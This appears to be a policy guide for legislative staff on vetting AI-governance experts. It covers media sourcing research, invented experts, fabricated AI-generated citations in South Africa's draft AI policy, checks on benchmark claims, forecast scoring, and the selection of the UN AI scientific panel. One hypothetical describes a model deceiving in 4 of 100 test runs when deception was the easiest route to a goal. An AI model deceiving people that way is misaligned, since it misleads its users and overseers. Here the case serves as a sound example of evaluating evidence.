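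These methods are mostly advice from experience, and their supporters disagree about how well they work. Reich and two colleagues argued in 2020 that journalists could sometimes judge rival experts reliably. But in his interview with Time, Reich said the strategies worked only "arbitrarily".

### Who speaks about AI in the news

Research has long suggested that companies get the most space in AI coverage. In 2018 the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reported on eight months of articles in six British news outlets. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government.

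Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found a larger industry share in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked for commercial technology companies, and the other 33 percent came from government, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere. *Selective Perspectives*, a summary of the full study, puts the share from civil society organisations at 6 percent. Reporters also tended to call company staff "experts", while one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

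The 67 percent figure covers everyone quoted, including people whom reporters were writing about. A story about a lawsuit against an AI company has to quote the company, which isn't a judgement of its expertise. Barakat works for a firm that wants newsrooms to quote a wider range of people, and she studied one newspaper for three months. Still, the difference in labels doesn't depend on the count, and it could mislead an aide who takes the word "expert" at face value.

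In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues take the more useful approach of classifying speakers by the kind of knowledge they bring. They analysed articles about text-generating AI published in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. They divide contributory experts into epistemic experts, who produce or explain knowledge about how the technology works and what its limits are, and performative experts, who can build AI applications but may not be able to explain them. They count ethicists and specialist writers as interactional experts. Politicians and ordinary users count as AI experts only if their statements show some knowledge of AI itself.

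Scientists and businesspeople were the two largest occupational groups in the coverage and appeared almost equally often, which counts against the usual complaint that business dominates. But practical knowledge of developing AI, which came mostly from business, outweighed both scientific explanation and ethical assessment. Lüders and colleagues conclude that independent assessments of how well the technology worked were scarce. A legislator who read those newspapers would have heard from many scientists but still relied largely on the companies to learn what the products could do.

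They treat the two contributory types as belonging to social groups such as research institutions and AI corporations, so a chief executive who has never trained a model could count as someone who can build one. If such people were counted this way, the articles contained even less technical knowledge than the results suggest.

Companies and scientists may be crowding other people out of public debate about AI. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), a study of the debate about AI art, cites Zai and colleagues (2025), who found that economic and scientific figures have disproportionate standing in public debate about AI, while ethical and social questions recede into the background. It also cites research showing that coverage of AI art tends to present AI as either a threat or a tool, which leaves out artists' more detailed worries about their work.

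These studies measure who gets to speak, not who is right. Campaigners can be as wrong as chief executives, so the studies can't show how large each group's share should be. The American and German samples also end in spring 2024, and reporters may choose experts differently now that AI is a much bigger political subject.

### From a quotation to a hearing

Carlson describes what Time calls "mutual legitimation". An expert and a newspaper both gain authority when the newspaper quotes the expert, even if neither has tested the other.

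Suppose a reporter quotes a consultant who happened to answer the phone on the day of a big AI release. The next reporter finds the quotation in a search and calls the same consultant. After ten articles, a conference organiser who wants a recognisable name invites the consultant to speak. The consultant's biography then lists the press coverage and the conference, and a committee aide looking for a clear speaker finds it online and invites the consultant to testify. Each of these choices is sensible, but nobody has read the consultant's work. By Goldman's reasoning about followers, the articles, the conference and the invitation to testify together provide about as much evidence of expertise as the first phone call.

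The evidence for this loop is strongest for its first step. Research shows that reporters reuse each other's experts. Newsrooms differ, though. Krause and Gilles studied two German television news programmes during the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. *Heute Journal* used six academics for its 17 long interviews with university experts, while *Tagesthemen* used 16 academics for 20 interviews. So editors on similar programmes covering the same war could find new experts when they tried.

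Melanie Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that German journalists covering Covid-19 tended to choose scientists with high expertise in the disease, although earlier research had mostly found a poor match between scientific standing and media appearances. Virology is an established discipline with a publication record that reporters can search. That kind of check probably helps reporters less in AI governance, which is not an established discipline.

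The later steps are less well documented. Time cites a German study which found that experts in the media act as informal advisers, alerting politicians to new problems and sometimes giving them support for decisions they have already made. This connects the news to policy but doesn't show that quotations lead to invitations. The last step is plausible mainly because committee staff have little time, and the procedures that the Congressional Research Service describes do not require them to read a witness's work. Hanimann found that politicians also judge experts they read about partly by employer and by whether they agree with them.

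Conference appearances are especially weak evidence of expertise. A main-track speaker at a research conference like NeurIPS has had a paper accepted by reviewers. Industry conference organisers choose speakers who will attract an audience, and some sell speaking slots as part of a sponsorship deal. An aide who sees "keynote speaker" on a CV can ask the organiser who chose the speaker, and whether the speaker or their employer paid for the slot.

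### What visibility does show

Someone who appears often in the news can probably explain a difficult subject to people who don't know it. This matters to a committee because even a knowledgeable witness is little use to members who can't follow the testimony. Regular appearances also show that a person is willing to take questions in public, and leave dated statements that an aide can later compare with events.

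Experts may not face very hard questions on television. Krause and Gilles observed that interviewers do not challenge experts as they do politicians. Krause and Gilles counted 335 expert appearances on the two German programmes. Of these, 217 were clips inside a report, usually under 30 seconds and often with the question cut out, and the other 118 were interviews of about two to nine minutes. An aide can learn something about an expert from the interviews, but little from a clip except that a producer chose to use it.

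Television interviews also lead academics away from what they know best. Academics made 37 percent of the 335 appearances, and in the longer interviews they hardly mentioned research, including their own. Interviewers mostly asked what would happen next and what it meant for Germany. Albæk found the same shift in Danish newspapers, where the use of researchers as sources rose sevenfold between 1961 and 2001 while their role moved from explaining their own findings to commenting on events. An AI researcher on the evening news may therefore be an expert in image recognition answering questions about jobs.

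The German academics handled this fairly well. They generally ruled out some outcomes and described a few possible ones instead of making firm predictions. An expert who does the same on AI when pressed for a yes or no has shown some judgement. Fame is a poor guide, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that better-known experts made less accurate forecasts.

A low media profile isn't evidence that someone lacks expertise. Some people decline interviews, some have employers who forbid them, and some are never asked. Only five of the 37 long interviews with academics that Krause and Gilles analysed were with women, and research on news has consistently found that women are underrepresented among expert sources.

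### Five invented employees and a false official

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, announced that a website called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. The site has no connection with the newspaper *USA Today*. EFF staff tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. On 9 June the site published another article, which quoted a nonexistent EFF executive director.

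Techdirt, a technology news site that republished the statement, links to the articles. One is about police cameras, a subject on which readers would expect EFF to comment, and another is about a man missing in Japan. The articles tied the invented experts to a real organisation, so an aide searching for EFF's view of police cameras could have found a confident quotation with a plausible name attached. EFF does not know whether a person or an AI system invented the experts.

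News sites can also attribute false quotations to real people. In September 2025 EFF reported that the technology site WinBuzzer had published false quotations from two EFF employees, with links to articles that neither had written. The site's editor apologised and said he had relied too much on AI tools.

The second case involved a man who appeared in person. On 29 April 2026 the Hawaiʻi Department of the Attorney General warned that he was presenting himself as the state's chief technology officer at Bitcoin 2026, a cryptocurrency conference then under way in Las Vegas (*Department of the Attorney General Warns Public of Individual Impersonating Hawaiʻi State*, 2026). He had made similar claims at earlier conferences and on social media. The state's chief information officer said that he had never worked for the state. Each earlier appearance would have made the next organiser less likely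 to check his claim, just as being quoted in one newspaper helps a commentator get quoted in another.

An ordinary web search might not have exposed either case, since it would have turned up the articles and social media profiles. ISD's *AI-fuelled scams build fake experts to manipulate investors* (2026) describes criminals who use AI to fill the web with false websites and press coverage, so people who search "just to check" find more false material. It is safer to contact the institution the person claims to represent, using details from its official website rather than the person's biography. The Hawaiʻi Department of the Attorney General gives organisers much the same advice. The times below are rough estimates.

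| What the person or article offers | Check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A named employee of an organisation | Look for the name on the organisation's own staff page | One or two minutes |
| A quotation from a real employee | Open the link to the original, or email the employee if there is no link | Under a minute for the link, up to a day for a reply |
| A senior government post | Find the office on the government's website and phone it | Five to ten minutes |

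EFF publishes its staff list with biographies, so the first check would have exposed all five invented experts and the false director. The third check would have stopped the man in Las Vegas before he reached the stage. A staff page can be out of date, so if a name is missing, the next step is to phone or email the organisation.

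## Checking an expert's claims and record, and weighing the signals together

A phone call can confirm that a person holds the job they claim. Checking whether what they say is true takes longer, but someone with no training in AI can do much of it. The checks below start with the quickest, and the times are rough estimates.

| Check | Rough time | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the sources the expert cites | One or two minutes each | A source does not exist |
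| Read the passage the expert relies on | Ten to thirty minutes each | The passage is about something else, or has a caveat the expert dropped |
| Ask a rival expert for the strongest objection | One email and a few days' wait | The expert replies to everything except the objection |
| Ask the expert what would change their mind | Two or three emails, since first answers are often vague | Nothing would |
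| Compare the expert's past statements with events | Half a day or more | No past statement was definite enough to be wrong |

An aide could run the first two checks on everyone on a list and save the others for the last few candidates.

### Sources that do not exist

On 10 April 2026 the South African government published a Cabinet-approved draft national AI policy for public comment. The 86-page draft had 67 references and proposed several new institutions, including an AI ethics board, an AI safety institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI.

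An organisation called Article One asked the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, for more time to comment on an AI policy. Days later, someone told the person who wrote Article One's letters that a journal in the policy's reference list did not exist. The letter writer checked further and found six invented sources, according to a first-person account in GroundUp, *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*. Article One wrote to Malatsi again with the list, and MyBroadband reports that the news site News24 published its own investigation the next day.

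News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) describes how reporters checked the policy's references by searching for the articles, looking in the volumes where they should have appeared and writing to the journals' editors. They found no trace of one journal, the *AI Policy Journal*. Other journals were real but had not published the articles. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* said that nobody with the surname of one supposed author had ever published there. Johan Fourie, an economic historian, checked three of the references and could not find them either. News24 counted at least six invented references but could not establish the exact number.

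Checking the references required no knowledge of AI. At two minutes each, one person could have looked up all 67 in a little over two hours. In September, Malatsi said, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography," which is the headline of an article by Whitehead (2026).

The department at first told News24 that these were "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance. But on 26 April Malatsi withdrew the draft. He said the failure had damaged its integrity and credibility, and that the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper checks, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

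A month later members of parliament asked how it had happened, at a hearing described in Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The department's head, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said two officials, both now suspended, had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without telling anyone. She also pointed to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background, but would not confirm that the invented references came from it. The committee doubted that two people's actions could explain a failure that had passed through drafting, review and approval. Malatsi accepted that the department had a problem with its systems as well as its people.

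Two South African departments suspended staff in less than a week over invented references in documents the Cabinet had approved, TechCentral reported. One was Home Affairs. Many references in its white paper gave real titles with the wrong authors and dates, according to Legalbrief. Someone who searched only for the titles would have missed these errors, so an aide also needs to match the author, journal and year. Home Affairs hired two law firms, partly to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

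Malatsi then appointed seven outside experts to check the policy's evidence and references. They work without pay and had to declare conflicts of interest. The department still does the drafting. When the hearing turned to whether government had the ability to lead AI policy, he said, "The truth of the matter is we don't." The national science academy, ASSAf (2026), wants officials to disclose when they use AI, record where their information comes from and submit the result to independent experts. The department formally withdrew the policy on 12 June and planned to publish a new draft in January 2027, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). That date has since slipped to March at the earliest.

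People disagree about how much an invented reference should count against a document. Malatsi told parliament that much of the policy's content had not faced significant challenge (Dludla, 2026, *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*). Fourie thought that doubts would spread to the whole document. Each view suits a different reader. A specialist in regulation can judge a proposed AI ethics board on its merits and ignore the footnotes. Someone who cannot judge the proposals has to rely on signs of care, and the reference list is one of the few they can check.

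A consultancy case supports Fourie's view. Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 to study the merger of three universities. Deloitte stated in the report that it had used AI to gather research, summarise and proofread, so it had made the disclosure that was missing in South Africa. Critics, starting with a post on Reddit, still found references to sources that do not exist, which Deloitte called minor errors. *Guardian Australia* then checked the sums in the appendix, which takes as little effort as looking up a reference, and found that two costs adding up to A$659 million appeared as A$399 million. The state government says it was told that the mistakes do not change the findings, but it wants a refund (Stanciuc, 2026, *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report*).

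### Sources that say something else

An expert can cite a real source that doesn't support the claim. Careful people make this mistake too. Tran and colleagues, for example, described a study of academic papers as a study of AI policy documents. An aide should open the source, search for the number or phrase the expert used, and compare what the source measured with what the expert said it measured. If the source only repeats a figure, the aide should trace it to its origin. If the source is a preprint, a later version may have changed the figure.

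One email to a cited researcher can often settle a doubt about a citation. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a Canadian nursing academic, told a reporter that a paper listed under her name in another government report did not exist, and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

### Matching a claim about an AI system to the test

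Many of the sources AI experts cite are test results. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives policymakers three questions to ask about these results: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

The brief distinguishes claims about a criterion that a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from claims about an abstract construct, such as intelligence. High scores on a standardised maths test are good evidence that a model will work as a calculator, but much weaker evidence that it is intelligent.

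To decide whether claim and test match, Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity, a term for how well the evidence supports an interpretation of a score. In plain words, they ask:

- whether the test covers all the relevant cases (content validity)
- whether its results agree with a standard that people already have good reason to trust (criterion validity)
- whether it measures the thing named in the claim, or something else such as skill at taking tests (construct validity)
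- whether the result would hold in other settings (external validity)
- what happens when people act on the score, and whether it puts some groups at a disadvantage (consequential validity)

Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the subjects get about 65 percent right. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such multiple-choice questions. It gives less support to claims about specialised science in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives very little support to the claim that a model can reason at graduate level about any subject.

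The brief calls these ratings subjective, and another rater might be more generous. It also dates from September 2025, and AI systems have since proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, an ability no multiple-choice test could have measured. A broad claim can therefore be true even when the test cited for it is narrow, so the aide should ask the expert for better evidence before rejecting it.

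The questions work equally well on people who praise a model and people who fear it. Suppose a company says its model refuses dangerous requests, and its evidence is 1,000 requests in English, each made once. That supports a claim about single requests in English, but doesn't show what happens in other languages, after ten attempts, or once a user has modified the model. Suppose a safety group says the same model deceives people, and its evidence is a scenario in which deception was the easiest way to finish a task. The model deceived in 4 of 100 runs. That supports the claim that the model sometimes deceives under that kind of pressure, which could matter a great deal if millions of people use it, but the aide still needs to know how often ordinary use creates that pressure.

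These distinctions affect law as well as debate. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark results to classify models by risk.

### Objections, and what would change the expert's mind

An aide who cannot find the flaw in an expert's argument can ask someone else to look for it, ideally someone who has worked on the same subject and reached a different conclusion, which is not the same as belonging to the opposing political camp. It helps to ask for the strongest objection to one claim, in writing, without comment on the expert's character. The aide can then send the objection to the expert and ask for a reply.

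Suppose an expert says that testing before release would catch any model able to help write malware. A rival objects that testers get a few weeks while attackers get months. The expert could produce evidence that a few weeks are enough, attack the rival's funding, or narrow the claim to models that can be made to help with little effort. Narrowing the claim is not a defeat. If the rival accepts the narrower version, the aide has a statement that two opponents agree on and that neither would likely have conceded if it were false. Few kinds of evidence available to an outsider are better. An objection alone means little, because someone will object to almost anything.

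An expert's answer about what would change their mind is useful if it names something that could happen, and a date. "If outside testers find nothing in the next three models that the company missed, I'll stop asking for outside testing" is a useful answer, unlike "I would need to see convincing evidence." By Goldman's ratio, a factual claim gives the listener no information if the expert would make it whatever the evidence showed. This applies to campaigners for a pause in AI development and to lobbyists against any rule. It doesn't apply to values, so a philosopher who thinks that companies may not impose risks on people without their consent doesn't have to name an experiment that would refute that view.

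### Claims of inside knowledge

People who work in AI governance often base claims on conversations that nobody else heard. They say, for example, that the ministry privately supports a bill, or that the companies know what is coming. These claims are sometimes true, since people who talk to officials do learn things from them, but they can be wrong even when the speaker is honest.

If 30 of an agency's 100 staff favour a licensing rule, an advocate for the rule may still find that eight of the ten she knows there support it, because people tend to meet through shared jobs, friends and opinions. She can then truthfully report that most of the people she talks to at the agency support the rule. Her contacts also have a reason to overstate their support, since she will cause less trouble if she thinks they are allies. She has reasons to believe them, because funders and recruits like a campaign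 that is close to winning. These pressures are weaker when someone says that an institution opposes them, though a campaigner may still gain by exaggerating its hostility.

South African officials rewriting the country's withdrawn AI policy told members of parliament in November that they had no mandate to brief them (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026). The new draft will stay private until the Cabinet approves it for comment, which is not due before March 2027 (Whitehead, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, 2026). Until then, MPs cannot check a consultant's claims about its contents.

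The member can still ask who told the consultant, whether that person has any say in the decision, and whether anyone will confirm the claim. The member can also ask the consultant for a dated, written version of the claim and compare it with the draft when that appears. The same approach works for an AI company's employee who says that unreleased models can do something startling. If the claim is true, some public sign of it will usually appear before long, and the employee can say what that sign would be.

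### Forecasts as a record

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence a novice can get, and forecasts are the easiest part of a record to check. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the classic study of expert forecasts, Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. They seldom beat simple statistical rules, and the best-known did worse than the lesser-known. Those who explained everything with one big idea also did worse than those who drew on many. The study is now old, and it did not cover AI.

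Policymakers can score a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability the expert gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An expert who gave 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25. If an expert makes ten forecasts at 80 percent and eight come true, the average is 0.16. One correct forecast is very little evidence of expertise, because many people will have guessed the same way. A statement with no probability or date, such as "AI will transform the economy", cannot be scored.

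A record of dated forecasts that came true can partly offset concern about an expert's financial interest, because anyone can check it. But a record from a single period can mislead. If AI advances quickly in that period, someone who always predicts faster progress will look wise whether or not they understand what is driving it, and might do badly if progress slowed.

Nobody can score forecasts about the distant future in time to help a committee. An aide who hears that AI will outperform most professionals by some date decades away should ask the forecaster what they expect to see in the next twelve months if the forecast is right.

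A good record of predicting what AI will be able to do does not show skill in policy. Someone who correctly predicted that models would pass a hacking test by 2026 has shown that they understand models. But whether a licensing rule would reduce hacking depends on how companies would respond, how fast an agency could hire inspectors and what a court would allow. This is a hybridized question in Ballantyne's sense, meaning that answering it takes evidence and methods from more than one field.

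Policy records are also harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened without the rule. But an aide can check whether a former official correctly predicted which bills would pass, how many firms would comply, or how many months an agency would need to set up an office. When the question is whether a rule would work, a modest record on these predictions is more useful than an excellent record of predicting benchmark results.

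### Weighing the signals together

The rest of this section uses invented numbers, since nobody has measured the real ones for AI governance. Suppose that 100 people offer to advise a committee on AI safety testing, and that 20 of them are experts in it. On their CVs, 70 percent of the experts and 20 percent of the rest list a well-known employer. That is 14 experts and 16 others, so if the aide picks one of these 30 people at random, the chance of getting an expert is 47 percent.

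The aide next looks for press quotations, which 60 percent of the experts and 30 percent of the others have. If reporters found these people without regard to their employer, they will have quoted, on average, 8.4 of the 14 experts and 4.8 of the 16 others, and the chance that a quoted person is an expert rises from 47 to 64 percent. If reporters called them because of their employer, they will have quoted the same proportion of both groups, and the chance stays at 47 percent, though the press cuttings look the same in both cases.

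Suppose the aide skips the press and instead checks the work by reading the sources and getting a rival's objection. Sixty percent of the experts pass this check, and 5 percent of the others do. If passing does not depend on the employer, 8.4 experts and 0.8 others remain, so a person who passes has a 91 percent chance of being an expert.

Odds make the arithmetic quicker. The odds are the number of experts divided by the number of others:

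final odds = starting odds × (rate among experts ÷ rate among the rest), repeated for each independent signal

chance = final odds ÷ (1 + final odds)

The starting odds are 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. The employer multiplies them by 3.5, which gives 0.875. Press quotations that don't depend on the employer multiply the odds by 2, and a check of the work multiplies them by 12. If a signal depends on an earlier one, its multiplier should be calculated only from people who already have the earlier signal. When reporters choose people by employer, for example, credible and self-styled experts with that employer are equally likely to be quoted, so the multiplier for quotations is 1.

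The starting share of experts matters as much as the signals. The table keeps the same rates and changes only how many of the 100 are experts.

| What the aide knows | 20 experts in 100 | 5 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known employer | 47% | 16% | 3% |
| Employer and independent press quotations | 64% | 27% | 7% |
| Employer and a passed check of the work | 91% | 69% | 30% |

A list of names from several specialists might resemble the first column. An open call on a subject heavily covered in the news, with fees and publicity attached, could be closer to the last. There, even when a candidate has a famous employer and passes a check, the chance that the aide has picked the right person is only 30 percent. A second check with the same rates would raise that to 84 percent if it were independent of the other signals.

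The method also helps in judging people who lack a signal. Six of the 20 experts and 64 of the 80 others have no well-known employer, so a candidate without one has about a 9 percent chance of being an expert. Passing the check raises that to 53 percent, slightly higher than the 47 percent for someone with a well-known employer whose work nobody has checked. A candidate with a well-known employer who fails the check drops to 27 percent rather than zero, because 40 percent of the experts also fail, perhaps through a careless footnote or a slow reply.

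Nearly all of the gain comes from the fact that only 5 percent of non-experts pass the check. If the aide only confirms that the references exist, many more will pass, and if 30 percent do, the check is no more informative than independent press quotations. Anyone can now ask an AI model for a fluent memo and spend an afternoon making sure that its references are real. Only checks that take an aide longer, such as reading the cited passages and sending the rival's objection back for a reply, will keep separating experts from non-experts.

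## How the UN and other international bodies select expert panels

In late 2025, UN officials had more than 2,600 applicants for the 40 seats on the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and 193 governments would be entitled to vote on their selection. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It publishes an annual report and shorter briefs but may not recommend policies. Members serve unpaid three-year terms in a personal capacity.

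### From a resolution to a vote

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to publish his criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He had to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees were ineligible.

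The resolution has much less on how the panel should work. The June 2025 draft already gave fewer details than earlier versions, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by a civil society project. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Oweke writes that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. He negotiated the text for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the think tank.

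The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* invited specialists in AI, its uses in areas such as health and engineering, and related subjects such as ethics, law and public policy. Candidates had from 25 September to 31 October 2025 to fill in a form and email a CV of at most three pages, both in English. People from more than 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 applicants succeeded.

Three UN bodies reviewed the applicants: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, reviewers assessed every candidate's expertise and then picked 40 with the other criteria in mind. The FAQ gives no scores or weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much expertise the UN was willing to give up for balance. Even at ten minutes each, 2,600 applications would take one person about 11 working weeks,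 so the first round of review probably relied on what a short CV can show, such as posts, prizes and publications.

Guterres presented his list on 4 February 2026. In the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, he said the same three bodies would supply the panel's secretariat. Eight days later the Assembly appointed all 40 nominees by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote.

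The United States asked for the recorded vote and voted against, as did Paraguay. The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United States also said it would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it was concerned about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. Only the complaint about transparency concerns the selection, and it has some basis, since the UN publicly explained its criteria but not how it applied them.

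Ukraine, which abstained along with Tunisia, supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and called this a potential conflict of interest. Neznamov's UN biography lists him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, which is a narrower job than running the bank. Ukraine is at war with Russia and might have objected to any Russian nominee, but the concern about his employer is reasonable regardless of the war. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject Neznamov and accept the other 39 members.

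### What each criterion selects for

| Criterion | Whom it favours | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding expertise | People with publications, prizes and senior posts | People whose best work is confidential, such as testers inside companies |
| Interdisciplinary perspective | People who have worked across fields | Specialists who know one narrow subject better than anyone |
| Regional balance, and at most two people per nationality | People who know how AI works in places that build little of it | The third-best candidate from a large country |
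| At most two people per affiliation | People from a wide range of institutions | Nobody in particular, but members can still share funders or networks |
| Gender balance | Women, whom informal invitations often overlook | Some men from fields in which most senior researchers are men |
| Consideration for government nominees | People whom their own government knows and trusts | Critics of that government |
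| No pay for three years | People whose employers give them the time | Freelancers and staff of small charities |

The limit of two members per nationality had the largest visible effect. The 40 members hold 37 nationalities, and only the United States, China and Germany have two members each. If reviewers had judged 60 American applicants outstanding, they would have had to reject at least 58, however well they compared with successful candidates from elsewhere. Missing out on a seat is therefore almost no evidence against an American, Chinese or German expert.

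Nationality is also a poor guide to where a panel member works. According to the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, at least 11 of the 40 members have a post or affiliation at an American university or American-owned company, but only two of those 11 are on the panel as Americans. For example, Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University is counted under Iran, and Alvitta Ottley of Washington University in St. Louis under Saint Kitts and Nevis. Such members may know conditions in both countries, but someone who left a country as a student may know less about its hospitals or schools than their nationality suggests. An official who wants that knowledge should ask where the person has worked.

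The limit on affiliation has similar gaps. Princeton University and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most the rule allows, but the rule does not count networks. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine learning researchers, announced that four of its researchers were on the panel. They work in Cambridge, Zurich, Tübingen and Warsaw, so they are unlikely to vote as a bloc, but members of one network are more likely to share assumptions than unconnected researchers.

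### Breadth against depth

Any panel of 40 that covers every region and many disciplines has few people for each subject. The panel split into seven working groups, on AI science; uses in society; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; personal wellbeing and child safety; and management and governance. If each member joined one group, the average group had fewer than six people. The security group also had to cover AI's environmental effects, and a specialist in one subject would not normally be able to check claims about the other.

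Most members are computer scientists, and economics and law seem thinly covered. Only one biography, Leslie Teo's, mentions work as an economist, and none mentions practising or teaching law. The biographies are two or three sentences long and leave a lot out, and one of the co-chairs told the Assembly that the panel included lawyers. Still, an official who wants to know whether a licensing rule would survive a court challenge should seek advice outside the panel.

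Balance may add knowledge that a group of top machine learning researchers from a few universities would lack. United Nations University (2025) recommends that panels draw on social science, local knowledge and companies' experience, as long as they avoid conflicts of interest. Teo leads the development of a language model for Southeast Asia, and Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria co-founded Masakhane, a network that works on African languages. They are better placed than most to notice when a model's safeguards fail in a language its developers hardly tested. Mennatallah El-Assady, an Egyptian member, says in UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* that AI models need to incorporate more cultures and languages. The Cumbrian sheep farmers had similarly useful local knowledge in the fallout dispute.

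Balance also helps governments accept the panel. Mexico praised the "solid balance" of the list, and Iran's representative said developing countries must have a voice. A correct finding can have no effect in a country that sees the experts behind it as outsiders serving foreign interests. But government support is not evidence that the findings are correct, and people who defend the panel's composition often treat acceptance and accuracy as the same benefit.

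Critics who think balance dilutes expertise can point to the panel's first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the panel, acknowledged the drawback when she addressed the Assembly in June. When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, "you build toward the center" (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). She called the result the floor of their concern, not the ceiling.

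Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report smooths over disagreements, although the panel's mandate is to document them as well as agreement. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the panel's choice of emphasis. He approves of one bullet point, on page 38, that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

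Ressa's account suggests that the mix of members did not cause the dilution. She said the panel found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues. She has an obvious reason to describe the process favourably, however, and nobody outside the panel has compared the drafts with the final text. A group of 40 specialists from one country would also drift towards the middle if it could publish only what nearly everyone accepted. The panel could keep its balance and dilute its findings less by printing minority views beside the majority's, with the evidence for each.

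The panel can also add depth later more easily than breadth, because the resolution lets it consult outside experts informally. In June the other co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said the panel might set up a formal way to do this. The AI Policy Lab (2025), a research group at Umeå University in Sweden, had proposed a panel of 35 to 50 people with a separate scientific board to review its work. The UN chose a panel of that size, but the resolution includes no review board.

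### The dispute over independence

During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and some part in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke reports that nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. He doubts that this worked, because four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. None of the four is on the panel as an American, so the nationality limit did not restrict those companies' presence.

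Other members also have business interests. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. Awa Bousso Dramé runs CoastGIS, a coastal mapping company. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business before moving to a Chinese research laboratory. Whether such ties matter depends on the subject. A stake in a coastal mapping company, for example, would seldom affect a member's view on chatbots.

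The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, advised by separate councils for industry and civil society. It also suggested allowing up to three people with industry ties in each working group. With seven groups, that would permit up to 21 such people, though they would have less authority than full members. This would let the panel use company knowledge without giving company employees a say over the final text, which seems a better answer to information capture than either a ban or full membership.

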